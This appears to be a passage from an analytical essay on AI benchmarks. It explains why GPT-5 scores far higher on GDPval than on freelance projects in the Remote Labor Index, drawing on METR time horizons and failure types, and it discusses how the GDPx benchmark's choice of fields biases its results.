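Task length explains some of the gap between GPT-5's results on GDPval and on freelance projects. A GDPval task takes an expert about seven hours on average, while the freelance projects took about 29 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about three and a half hours in METR's revised estimates. On METR's curve, that implies a 36% chance of success on a seven-hour task, 27% on one of 11.5 hours and 14% on one of 29 hours. The first figure is close to GPT-5's GDPval score, though this is partly luck, since GDPval counts wins in comparisons and METR counts passed tests. The other two are many times higher than its result on freelance work.

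The rest probably comes from differences in what the models had to produce. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, and they include instructions and reference files. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index also include animations, architectural plans, product designs and video games, for which an agent has to operate specialized software and judge how the result looks or sounds. METR had already found much shorter time horizons for work that depends on seeing a screen. In the Remote Labor Index, 45.6% of the failures involved work below a professional standard, and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed files.

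A whole project is also easier to fail than a single document. An agent that writes a good script and records a clear voice-over still fails if its video stops halfway through. The same arithmetic applies as for Epoch's ten requirements, so scores of 40% and 2% are compatible even for jobs of similar difficulty. GDPval's 40% is how often a professional judged one well-specified piece of work to be as good as an expert's, while the 2% is how often an agent could have replaced a freelancer from the brief to the finished files. Neither is the percentage of the economy that AI could automate.

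These scores are at least a year old, and GPT-5 is several generations behind current models. The scores are still useful for comparing the two tests, but they are a poor guide to how much freelance work an agent could do in December 2026.

Both tests also depend on which jobs their designers chose. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticize GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. They argue that AI's effects are very uneven and that a measure of frontier progress should concentrate on the fields where the best models matter most. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance, law and software engineering, and leaves out government and real estate. That choice is sensible for an investor, but it biases a test of general ability in AI's favor, because fields where AI is already valuable are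 likely to be the ones where it does well.

GDPx offers a recent test of the ranking claim. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall across the 11 fields, yet Kan and colleagues describe it as bad at software engineering. A buyer choosing among that month's models by their coding results would have passed it over.
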